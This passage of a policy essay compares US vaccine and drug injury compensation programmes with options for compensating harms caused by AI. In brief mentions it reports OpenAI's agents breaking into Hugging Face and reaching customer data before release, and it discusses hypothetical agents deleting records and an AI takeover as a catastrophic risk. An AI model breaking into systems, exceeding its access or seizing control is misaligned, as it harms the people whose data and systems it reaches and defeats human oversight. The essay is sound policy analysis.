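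Flu claims also raise the overall success rate. The programme paid 86% of the flu petitions it decided from that period but only 52% of the rest. Excluding about 600 petitions that did not identify a vaccine raises the second figure to 59%. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the programme paid 49% of petitions. A parent whose child reacts badly to a routine vaccine therefore cannot expect a three in four chance of compensation.

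About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which HHS has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund can fail by turning away people a product injured or by paying people it did not injure. The programme's record is hard to judge because a settlement does not establish whether the vaccine caused the injury. The court in *Althen* thought Congress wanted close calls to go to the claimant. This is reasonable when awards are modest and the government has encouraged people to take the product, but it means some of the money goes to people with unrelated illnesses.

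HRSA writes that the programme compensates about one person for every million doses distributed. Its own table lists 11,050 people compensated and 5.65 billion doses, which is almost two per million. Neither figure is an injury rate, because some injured people never file a claim or file too late. Anna Kirkland, who has studied the programme, writes in Live Science that many people miss its three-year deadline.

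### How often the CICP pays

The CICP had decided 7,407 COVID-19 claims by June 1, 2026, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had found 109 eligible and paid 60 of them. Another 6,745 claims were waiting for a decision. The agency refused 7,298 claims for these reasons:

- 2,944 claimants (40%) did not submit the medical records it had requested;
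- 2,633 (36%) missed the one-year deadline;
- 1,457 (20%) did not meet the standard of proof or did not have a covered injury;
- 264 (4%) blamed a product that the programme does not cover, or did not specify one.

Four in five refusals therefore had nothing to do with the strength of the medical evidence.

The programme was not ready for a pandemic. It received 491 claims in its first decade and more than 13,000 COVID-19 claims by June 2024, according to GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*. GAO found that the programme had four staff and no way to submit a claim online when the pandemic began. Claims that went through medical review took an average of 24 months. Those that failed the initial check, often because of a missed deadline, took 14 months, partly because staff and claimants exchanged letters about missing documents.

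Claimants who ask for reconsideration after a refusal cannot submit new documents. By July 2024, separate panels had reviewed 392 requests and reversed three decisions, and those three claims only moved on to medical review. The payments were small too. By June 2024, fourteen people had received a total of about $419,000 for COVID-19 injuries.

HRSA has since hired more staff, and it decided about 4,500 claims in the two years to June 2026. At that pace, it will need until mid-2029 to clear the claims it already has.

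### The same illness under two sets of rules

Suppose two neighbours develop Guillain-Barré syndrome two weeks after vaccination. One had a seasonal flu shot, and the other had Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in 2021.

The first neighbour's illness is on the VICP's injury table, so the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. He has three years to file, and the fund pays his lawyer. The second neighbour has to file with the CICP within one year of his shot, and he may spend much of that year learning to walk again. The CICP has no injury table for COVID-19 vaccines, so he needs strong scientific evidence that the vaccine caused his paralysis. He also has to pay for any lawyer himself, and he cannot appeal to a court if the agency refuses his claim.

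| | VICP | CICP, COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decided claims found eligible | 50% since 1988; 74% for petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 | 1.5% |
| Time to a decision | Two to three years on average | 24 months on average with medical review, as of June 2024 |
| Deadline | Usually three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Proof for an injury not on a table | More likely than not | Compelling, reliable and valid evidence |
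| Who decides | A special master | Agency staff |
| Lawyers' fees | The fund pays, even for most losing claims | The claimant pays |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |

The deadline and the paperwork explain less of the gap than the number of claims refused for those reasons suggests. Of the COVID-19 claims it decided on the evidence, the CICP found 7% eligible. If it had waived the deadline and collected the missing records itself, its overall success rate would still have been only about 7%, assuming the claims it refused for those reasons were as strong as the others.

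The higher standard of proof and the lack of settlements probably explain much of the rest, and the absence of a table also contributes. The CICP has found 40 of its 597 other decided claims eligible, also about 7%, even though many of those claimants missed the deadline or sent incomplete records. Most of the 40 had received the 2009 swine flu vaccine, and the programme's table for pandemic flu lists Guillain-Barré syndrome.

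The claims also differ. Hundreds of millions of Americans received COVID-19 vaccines within a couple of years, so many fell ill afterwards by coincidence. About 3,100 of the COVID-19 claims concern other products, such as treatments, or do not identify the product. VICP claimants usually have lawyers, who may not be paid for a baseless petition and so have a reason to turn weak cases away. The VICP would therefore have paid fewer than 74% of the COVID-19 claims, but almost certainly many more than 109.

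### A slow and adversarial programme

Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, is the VICP's main academic critic. For *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), she studied nearly three decades of the program's work because reformers wanted similar tribunals for medical malpractice. She concluded that its special procedures had "largely failed to expedite adjudications" or to make compensation more rational.

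Congress had tried to prevent this with deadlines. It first gave special masters 365 days to decide a petition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), some lawmakers soon worried that the programme was becoming too formal and adversarial. In 1989 Congress cut the limit to 240 days and let claimants withdraw their petitions and sue if a special master missed the deadline.

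The shorter deadline did not produce faster decisions. GAO's 1999 audit, *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, found that only about 14% of claims had finished within the year that Congress originally expected. In 2014 GAO reported that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or about three and a half without the autism claims. Insurance Journal's *Vaccine Claims System Slow to Compensate Injured* (2014) reported that fewer than 7% of 7,876 claims unrelated to autism had met the 240-day target. Hundreds had taken more than a decade, and several people had died before receiving any money. Decisions have since become somewhat faster, but they still take three to four times the statutory limit on average.

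Engstrom argues that some disputes about cause are difficult whoever decides them, and that aids such as an injury table settle some disputes but create others. For example, if a table requires symptoms within 72 hours, it settles a case in which they began after 20 hours, but lawyers may fight over one in which they began after about 70. She also thinks it is very hard to keep the process from becoming adversarial. In the VICP, the claimant faces lawyers from the Justice Department. Lawyers' fees and costs made up 4% of the fund's spending in fiscal year 2000 and 31% in 2025, partly because awards had become smaller. In ordinary courts, injured people's lawyers commonly take about a third of the award.

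She doubts that foreign schemes are a good guide for the United States, which has better-funded injury lawyers, a stronger habit of contesting claims and weaker social services. New Zealand's no-fault car insurance has been widely regarded as a success, while many American states repealed theirs after it became slow and expensive. That is a reason not to promise Americans the six-month decisions of Japan's drug injury fund. But staffing affects delay at least as much as the adversarial process, which can't be the whole explanation because the CICP has no hearings or opposing lawyers and still took two years.

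Law professor Dorit Reiss replied in *"A Dose of Reality" Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP* (2015) that the programme's flaws do not make it a failure. She argued that people with valid claims would have a harder time in court. Renée Gentry, a lawyer who represents claimants, told CBS News that one injured claimant, Jacob, will have care for the rest of his life because of the programme.

Reiss is probably right that most people do better under the VICP than they would in court, though nobody has good figures on this. The VICP requires no proof of fault and accepts weaker scientific evidence than courts usually do. Someone who hurt a shoulder during a flu shot would have no claim against the manufacturer, because nothing was wrong with the vaccine. Reiss's argument is weaker for a child with severe injuries and strong evidence of a manufacturer's wrongdoing, because a jury could award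 far more for pain and suffering than the VICP's maximum of $250,000.

### Who controls the injury table

Both programmes pay more readily for injuries listed in their injury tables, and the health secretary decides which injuries are listed. In 2017 HHS added shoulder injuries to the VICP's table. The Congressional Research Service reports that HHS issued a rule to remove them in January 2021, then rescinded it after the change of administration. Which officials were in charge determined whether thousands of people had to prove their cases, although the medical evidence had changed little in those months.

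The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has said that the special masters often "display an extreme bias" in the government's favour, according to Bloomberg Government. Journalists have speculated that he may add autism to the table. If 5,000 families, about as many as joined the Omnibus Autism Proceeding, each then received $1 million, the payments would use up the fund's balance of about $4.7 billion. Families whose claims do have scientific support would have to wait for Congress or for new tax revenue. Opponents could challenge the change in court under the law that bars arbitrary agency decisions, but a lawsuit might take years.

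The secretary's advisers can have interests of their own. Andrew Downing, a lawyer for people with vaccine injuries, has advised Kennedy on overhauling the programme. KFF Health News reports that Downing and about a dozen other lawyers have moved hundreds of clients from the VICP to civil suits.

The injury table for COVID-19 vaccines has been delayed for years. HRSA began work on it in February 2022 and asked the National Academies to review the evidence, which took until April 2024. HRSA planned to publish a proposal that November, but HHS was still only preparing to draft a table in 2026. An entry for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, would be easy to justify because researchers have established that some COVID-19 vaccines can cause it. But even that entry would have to go through the federal process for making regulations, in which the agency takes public comments and replies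 to them.

Another option is to move COVID-19 claims to the VICP, which would require an act of Congress. A bipartisan House bill introduced in 2023, the Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act, would have done this, but Congress did not pass it. People have filed about 11,000 COVID-19 vaccine claims with the CICP. The VICP decides about 1,300 petitions a year and already had more than 3,400 pending in September 2025. At that rate, deciding all 11,000 claims from the start would take more than eight years. Congress would also have to extend the three-year filing deadline, which has passed for most people vaccinated in 2021.

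HHS announced measures on vaccine injuries on October 8, 2026. They include a clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). *HHS launches 4 new vaccine injury research, reporting initiatives* (Gleeson, 2026) describes the aim as better reporting, tracking, research and treatment. The measures could produce evidence for a more accurate table, and patients with poorly understood injuries may get better care. But paying doctors for reports will probably increase the number they file, even if vaccines are no more dangerous than before. If officials treated the increase as proof of harm, they could use it to justify adding injuries that vaccines do not cause.

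### Choices for an AI fund

If Congress creates a fund for AI injuries, the easiest mistake to avoid is fixing amounts in dollars, like the VICP's $250,000 limits, which Congress could have raised at any time but hasn't. The law that creates the fund should make every fixed payment rise automatically with prices.

Hiring enough people to decide claims is harder because nobody knows how many claims there will be. Congress limits the VICP to eight special masters, although annual filings rose by 62% between fiscal years 2015 and 2025. An AI fund could also face a sudden surge in claims, as the CICP did. If a faulty update made a popular health assistant recommend dangerous doses for a week, thousands of people might file within a few months. A Swedish official told GAO that Sweden's drug insurer kept its usual speed during the pandemic because it already had contracts for extra medical reviewers.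 An AI fund could sign similar contracts in advance and pay for the reviewers with a levy on developers. This would avoid the delay the CICP faced while it waited for Congress to approve money.

The deadline should run from the day the injured person learns that AI may have been involved. The man in Bonn learned this nine months after a diagnostic model missed his melanoma. If he had learned it after 13 months, a rule like the CICP's would have barred his claim before he knew he had one. The fund should also collect the evidence itself. Swedish patients can authorize their insurer to obtain their medical records, whereas the CICP has refused almost 3,000 COVID-19 claims because claimants did not send records. Having the fund collect evidence matters even more for AI, because the developer may hold the only complete log of what its model did.

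Politicians should have less control over the injury table. The secretary can ignore the VICP's advisory commission. A stronger version would let an expert panel with fixed terms propose entries, and would require the secretary to accept them or publish scientific reasons for refusing. Lawmakers should bar anyone who works for a developer or represents claimants from voting on the panel. The panel could still be slow or mistaken, so courts would need the power to review its decisions. But developers and claimants would have less to gain from lobbying each new administration.

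Finally, claimants need a way back to court. GAO found in 2014 that VICP claimants rarely used the 240-day exit, but more have used it recently, especially to join lawsuits against Merck over its HPV vaccine, Gardasil. The chief special master noted that one lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions. At least one claimant said her lawyer had encouraged her to leave the programme although she wanted compensation from it.

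The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could abolish the 240-day exit or stop paying the lawyers who use it. For an AI fund, denying payment is the better option if it applies only to lawyers who never meant to pursue the claim. The exit protects claimants when a fund has too few staff or an agency does not want to pay. Without it, they would be left waiting indefinitely, unable to sue the developer.

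If people must apply to the fund before suing, those who miss its deadline may also lose the right to sue. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that three people who had filed their VICP petitions too late could not sue Merck either. An AI law with the same rule and a short deadline could shut injured people out of both the fund and the courts.

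## Are AI harms enough like drug and vaccine injuries?

Lawmakers can learn from vaccine and drug schemes only where AI harms resemble the injuries those schemes handle. For example, a patient who takes a dangerous combination of drugs on a chatbot's advice has much the same injury as one whose doctor recommended it. But an AI-assisted attack on a power grid has little in common with a bad reaction to a flu shot. These differences limit the usefulness of some schemes more than others.

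### The chance that a product caused an injury

The VICP presumes that a vaccine caused any injury that fits its table. This presumption is reasonable only if the vaccine did cause most of those injuries. To check that, officials need an injury that recurs, a known period after vaccination in which it appears, and a background rate (how often unvaccinated people suffer the same injury).

Suppose an illness affects 10 in a million unvaccinated people over six weeks, and 30 in a million people in the six weeks after a vaccination. The relative risk (RR) is 3. About 10 of the 30 vaccinated patients would have become ill anyway, and the vaccine accounts for the other 20. If nothing else distinguishes these patients, the chance that the vaccine caused any one of their cases is 20/30, or 67%. The general formula is (RR − 1)/RR.

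| Relative risk | Chance that the exposure caused a given case |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 7 | 86% |
| 20 | 95% |

A relative risk above 2 means the exposure more likely than not caused the injury, which is the standard of proof in civil courts. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a federal court applied this test to people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 1976 swine flu vaccine (quoted in Schachtman Law, 2011). Overall, vaccinated people had seven times the normal risk, which implies an 86% chance that the vaccine caused a given case. But the court compared cases with a similar delay after vaccination, because an illness that starts many months later is more likely to be a coincidence.

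The formula can give the wrong answer when the conditions it depends on are not met. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) list these conditions in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written for American judges. The study must have found a real effect, the patient must resemble the people in the study, and the exposure must act independently of other causes. For example, smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but someone exposed to both has 50 to 60 times the usual risk, so neither figure applies to that person.

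Broadbent (2015) explains in *Epidemiological evidence in law* that the result is also only a minimum. Smoking can contribute to lung cancer even in someone who would have developed it without smoking, and the formula leaves such cases out. A relative risk below 2 therefore does not prove that the exposure was probably harmless. Other evidence can also raise the probability above 50%. Suppose the relative risk is 1.6, so that 16 exposed people fall ill for every 10 who would have anyway, and half of those 10 cases are genetic. If tests rule out the genetic cause for one patient, that leaves 6 extra cases and 5 background ones, and the chance that the exposure caused the illness rises from 38% to 55%.

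An average can hide large differences between people. Green and colleagues cite an example in which an average relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk for a tenth of the population with a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. If a companion chatbot affected the risk of self-harm in this way, a fund that used the average would put the chance of causation at 33% and refuse every claim, even though the chance for the vulnerable tenth would be 80%.

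*AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) asks how anyone could establish that a chatbot's replies led a person to self-harm. Researchers would first have to measure the chatbot's effect. Comparing users with non-users would not be enough, because lonely people may be more likely both to use a companion chatbot and to harm themselves. A randomized trial could separate the chatbot's effect from that of loneliness, but only for the version tested and only if the harm was common enough to detect.

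Some injuries are detectable only in a group, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026). Suppose a hiring model rejects 60% of women and 50% of equally qualified men. Bias then explains only a sixth of the women's rejections (a relative risk of 1.2), so no individual woman can show that it probably explains hers. But if the model rejected 6,000 women, it wronged about 1,000 of them. A group lawsuit or a fund could pay each of the 6,000 a sixth of her loss. The employer would pay the right total, although most of the money would go to women whom an unbiased model would also have rejected.

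These difficulties weaken the childhood vaccine model most, because its speed depends on the table. They matter less when an AI agent does the damage directly. Green and colleagues note that courts may not need scientific evidence when the mechanism is well understood or the injury follows immediately. For example, if an agent deletes a company's customer records, the company doesn't need epidemiological evidence to show what caused the loss.

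### When nobody can identify the maker

A victim may know what kind of product injured her but not which company made it. Between 1941 and 1971, American companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed a vaginal cancer so rare in young women that doctors call it a signature disease of DES. The link to the drug was clear, but the cancer took at least 10 or 12 years to appear, and about 200 companies had made DES using the same formula.

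Judith Sindell, whose mother took the drug DES, had a malignant bladder tumour and precancerous growths. She sued eleven companies, but the trial court dismissed her case because she could not show which company made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a rule from its 1948 decision on a hunting accident. Two hunters had fired carelessly in the same direction, and a shot from one of them hit a man in the eye. The court held both liable unless one could clear himself. In *Sindell*, it declined to apply that rule unchanged because only five of the 200 possible makers of the DES were before the court, and the responsible one might not be among them.

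The court voted four to three to adopt market-share liability instead. Each maker pays in proportion to its share of the market, as the Arizona State University article *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)* explains. If a woman with $1 million in losses sues companies that sold 40%, 30% and 20% of the drug, they pay her $400,000, $300,000 and $200,000, and she does not recover the remaining $100,000. Each company might pay for injuries it did not cause, but over many cases its payments would roughly match the harm it did cause. A company can still avoid liability by proving that it did not make the pills. One did so in Sindell's case because it began making DES only after she was born.

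*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) lists market-share liability among the existing doctrines that courts could apply to AI. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024), Lior suggests using it when nobody can tell which company in the industry is liable. This might help the woman whose bank login a thief stole using an unknown model.

But the DES rule was fair because every company's pills were equally dangerous, whereas some AI models are more dangerous than others. Suppose a developer with 5% of the market has such weak safeguards that thieves use its model for half of their attacks. Under market-share liability, it would pay for 5% of the damage, and its more careful competitors would pay for most of the rest. Courts could adjust the shares by testing how readily each model helps with such an attack, although thieves may have modified the model they used.

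The hunting rule may suit AI better when only two or three models could have carried out an attack and all their developers were careless. DES makers had no records of who took their pills, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can search its logs and may be able to clear itself. The rule would also give companies a reason to keep track of how people use their models, since a developer that released the weights usually can't clear itself this way.

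### Logs, safety records and replays

Better records could solve part of the causation problem. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose that frontier developers document each model from before training onward, including unexpected abilities, test results and the reasons for accepting a risk. They note that patients already struggle to show whether a doctor's mistake or a fault in an AI tool injured them, even though a doctor supervises the tool. They argue that causation will be much harder to prove for systems that act with little supervision.

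Health care cases are difficult partly because both an AI and a doctor contributed to the decision. When an AI agent acts alone, nobody has to separate its mistake from a doctor's, but it may be harder to divide responsibility among the companies behind the agent. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it. The paper proposes that a company should have to prove it owes less than its apparent share, as in American law on cleaning up polluted sites. A company that had removed the model's safeguards would owe more, and the original developer would owe less.

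Usage logs can establish that a particular model gave a particular answer, but safety documents are more useful for showing whether the developer took reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not carrying a working radio. Few tugboats had one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the value of the cargo it could save. They argue that courts could likewise treat a voluntary standard, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as evidence of reasonable practice even if most developers ignore it.

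Injured people also need access to records about the AI system. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have let claimants obtain documents about high-risk systems, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives the regulator, but not claimants, access to such documents. The new Product Liability Directive gives claimants much of this access, but only if they are individuals.

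An expert can also test what caused a model's answer by running the same conversation through the model many times, both as it was and with the missing safeguard added. Medicine has no equivalent, because nobody can observe whether a vaccinated patient would have fallen ill without the vaccine. Suppose the model gives the dangerous answer in 30 of 1,000 runs without the safeguard and in 10 of 1,000 with it. The relative risk is 3, so there is a 67% chance that the missing safeguard caused the answer.

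This works only if the developer has kept the old version of the model and everything the model had access to at the time. Few injured people can afford the expertise such an audit takes, so a fund or court would need its own experts. Replays also cannot show that a person acted on the answer, which was the hardest point for the woman on warfarin to prove.

### Many injuries at once

Vaccine injuries are rare and mostly independent of one another, so a fund can predict its costs. If a drug seriously injures one person in 10,000 and a million people take it, about 100 people will be injured, and the number will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. If a million people instead use an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of a failure that injures 10,000 of them, the average is still 100 injuries a year. But in most years nobody is injured, and in a year when the failure happens, the fund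 needs a hundred times its average budget.

Tran explains why AI harms may cluster in this way. Many companies build on the same few models, so an error in one model can spread to hospitals, banks and public agencies that have no other connection. Drugs can also injure many people, as thalidomide did, but doctors prescribe them one patient at a time, which gives regulators some chance to notice the first injuries. An AI agent that thousands of businesses run could damage all of them within hours.

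If an AI compensation fund paid the VICP's death benefit of $250,000, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost it $25 billion, over four times what the VICP has paid since 1988. A levy of only $2.50 a year on each of a billion users could raise that in ten years.

This estimate of the losses is low because it leaves out survivors with injuries and values each death at $250,000, far less than most people would consider adequate compensation. At $10 million a death, which is close to the figures US agencies use when weighing the benefits of safety rules, the total would be $1 trillion and the levy would be $100 per user a year.

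The larger problem is that the disaster could come before the fund is full. If it came after two years, the smaller fund would hold only $5 billion and could pay $50,000 for each death. If it were equally likely to come at any time in the ten years, the fund would on average hold half of what it needed. A higher levy would fill the fund sooner, but the fund would still be empty if a second disaster came soon after the first.

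A government could lend the missing $20 billion and recover it from the same levy over the next eight years, if a billion people kept using AI. Tran mentions catastrophe bonds, which avoid the delay because investors put up the money beforehand. The investors earn high interest but lose their money if the disaster happens. They buy such bonds for hurricanes because they have decades of storm records, and they would probably demand much higher interest for an AI disaster, because nobody knows how to price one.

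The possible scale of AI losses therefore makes funds that depend on a steady levy, including the VICP and Japan's relief fund, less suitable as models, and it strengthens the case for industry pools with a government backstop. Small, frequent AI losses are fairly comparable to ordinary drug injuries, and Tran reports that large insurers are already testing cover for losses from chatbots' false statements.

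### People who never agreed to the risk

A patient chooses to take a drug in the hope of benefiting from it, and she or her doctor can read the warnings first. The Hugging Face customers whose data OpenAI's agents reached had made no such choice. Warnings to users don't protect bystanders, so the prescription drug model loses one of its main protections when AI harms people who never used it.

Existing laws tend to treat bystanders better than users. The 1994 aircraft law and the waivers for space launches both let people on the ground sue. Even the VICP covers people who caught polio from someone given the oral vaccine, which contained a live virus that could occasionally spread. By this standard, a law like SB 3444, which would have taken away bystanders' claims without giving them anything in return, is hard to justify. Strict liability fits bystanders much better, since courts developed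 it largely for neighbours who had no say in the dangerous activity.

Consent is less clear-cut than this suggests. Infants don't choose to be vaccinated, and an office worker whose employer installs an AI system may have little more choice than a bystander. The strength of the argument depends on how easily a person could have avoided the risk.

AI also causes harms that drugs seldom do. Drug injuries are mostly bodily, whereas an AI agent may empty a bank account or deceive someone without physically injuring anyone. Ramakrishnan would extend negligence law to purely financial or emotional harm when a model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong. A drug-style fund that paid only for bodily injury would not compensate these victims.

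People can also deliberately misuse AI, for example to attack a hospital, which they can't do with a measles vaccine. The rate of an ordinary side effect is fairly stable, so last year's claims help predict next year's. Criminals, like terrorists, change their methods, so past misuse claims are a poor guide for setting an injury table or an insurance premium.

This doesn't mean developers should escape liability for misuse. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm that others cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues argue from this precedent that AI companies should remain responsible for misuse of their systems. The precedent fits cases where a thief steals a model's weights from a poorly guarded server, but it fits less well when a customer lies about why he wants an answer, because AI companies have to serve millions of strangers and nuclear operators don't.

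### Who benefits, and who should pay

Supporters of public compensation for vaccine injuries argue that families deserve help even when nobody is at fault. A child vaccinated against measles is less likely to infect a baby too young for the vaccine, and American states have long required several vaccines for school. Families therefore take a small risk partly for other people's benefit and partly because the law requires it. If a vaccine injures a child, it seems unfair to leave the family with the whole cost.

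Tran doubts that this reasoning extends to commercial AI. Private companies develop AI mainly for profit, and their products are not clearly a public good as vaccination is. If taxpayers paid for the injuries, the companies would keep the profits while the public bore the losses, and they would have less reason to be careful. Governments might also compete to attract developers by weakening their rules. Tran allows exceptions, including public-private partnerships and a government's own use of AI.

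Tran adds that a slow government response to an AI incident may do less damage than a slow response to a pandemic. This is probably true of most incidents, but it fits poorly with Tran's warning that an AI catastrophe could exceed any one country's capacity to respond.

Defenders of public funding can reply that AI's benefits also reach people who never pay for it. If a model helps a programmer find a flaw in widely used software, everyone who relies on the software is safer. If it helps a researcher find a treatment, patients benefit even if they have never used a chatbot. The contrast with vaccines also has exceptions, since the VICP covers tetanus vaccine even though tetanus does not pass from person to person.

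But this reply would also apply to lorries, electricity and fertilizer, which benefit people who never buy them, and their makers still pay for the injuries they negligently cause. Widespread benefits are a better reason to avoid making developers too cautious, which was Ramakrishnan's concern about strict liability, than to make taxpayers pay for injuries. Even the VICP, for which the case for public funding is strong, gets its money from a tax on vaccines.

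The argument for public money is strongest where people cannot refuse the risk. If a state agency uses a model to decide disability benefits, an applicant cannot take her claim elsewhere. Like a parent who must vaccinate a child before school, she must accept a risk imposed by the state, so the state should help pay for any resulting harm.

### Products that keep changing

A company that sells an approved drug generally needs the FDA's permission to change the formula, so doctors can collect evidence about the same product for decades. A frontier AI developer may replace a model within months, and its customers adapt the model before then.

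If a developer replaces a model within months, researchers may have too little time to find a pattern of injuries. Suppose an injury normally affects one person in 100,000 a year, and a model used by 2 million people doubles that rate. Over a full year there would be about 40 cases instead of 20, an excess too large to blame on chance. If the developer replaced the model after four months, there would be about 13 cases instead of 7. An excess that large would occur by chance about once in every 50 comparisons, so researchers who checked 50 kinds of injury would expect one false alarm, and nobody would be using that version by the time they had checked further.

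A compensation scheme can cover a product that changes somewhat over time. Manufacturers update the flu vaccine most years to match the strains in circulation, and the VICP treats each year's version as the same kind of product. This works because the versions are made in much the same way and most cause similar injuries. An injury table for AI could list a type of failure, such as an unauthorized payment, rather than a particular model, though it could not list every kind of bad advice.

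AI systems change constantly, which also makes the prescription drug scheme fit them less well. If approval applied to a single version, the agency would have to review every important update or let developers sell versions it had never examined. Ordinary lawsuits are better suited to frequent updates because a court needs to examine only the version that caused the injury, though it can do so only if the developer kept that version.

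Updates also let a developer correct every copy of a model on its own servers within hours, whereas a drug company cannot remove a pill that a patient has already swallowed. A developer that learns of a dangerous error and leaves it in place therefore has less excuse than a drug maker. However, Kierans and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities are harder to remove than an ordinary software bug and may require retraining. Updates also cannot reach copies that people have downloaded.

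### Harms that leave nobody to sue or pay

The worst AI harms might destroy courts, companies and governments, which large vaccine programmes and drug scandals have not done. Kierans and colleagues compare a takeover by an AI system that does not share human goals with a reactor meltdown, because either could cost more than a whole industry could pay. They also point out that the American cap on nuclear liability limits what operators owe, not the damage an accident can do.

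If a catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed everyone who might have sued, the AI developer that caused it would never pay damages. Suppose a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a catastrophe and could cut that to 1 in 10,000 by delaying a release for a year. The delay would save it nothing in damages, whether the law required proof of negligence or imposed strict liability. Its managers would have their own lives to protect, but they would bear only a tiny part of the harm and might not believe the estimate.

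This weakens every model that relies on payment after the event, including the shared fund. Even a government backstop cannot pay if the government does not survive. Weil's punitive damages for near misses would make developers pay earlier, but only if smaller failures come first and reach court.

Approval before release is the part of the prescription drug model that still applies. Even Ramakrishnan, who favours negligence over strict liability, concludes that regulation before harm occurs is "urgently required". Approval would have to begin earlier than it does for drugs because AI models, unlike drugs, can get out of the laboratory on their own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the models they ran on.

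Kierans and colleagues likewise accept that tort law cannot prevent every harm. They want developers to have a plan for halting work on a model that proves too dangerous, and an independent safety board with the power to stop that work. They would also cap the liability of companies that earn federal certification. The cap would not benefit a developer in a catastrophe that left nobody alive to sue, but it could still attract companies to certification by limiting what they pay for smaller disasters. Any reduction in the largest risks would have to come from the certification inspections.
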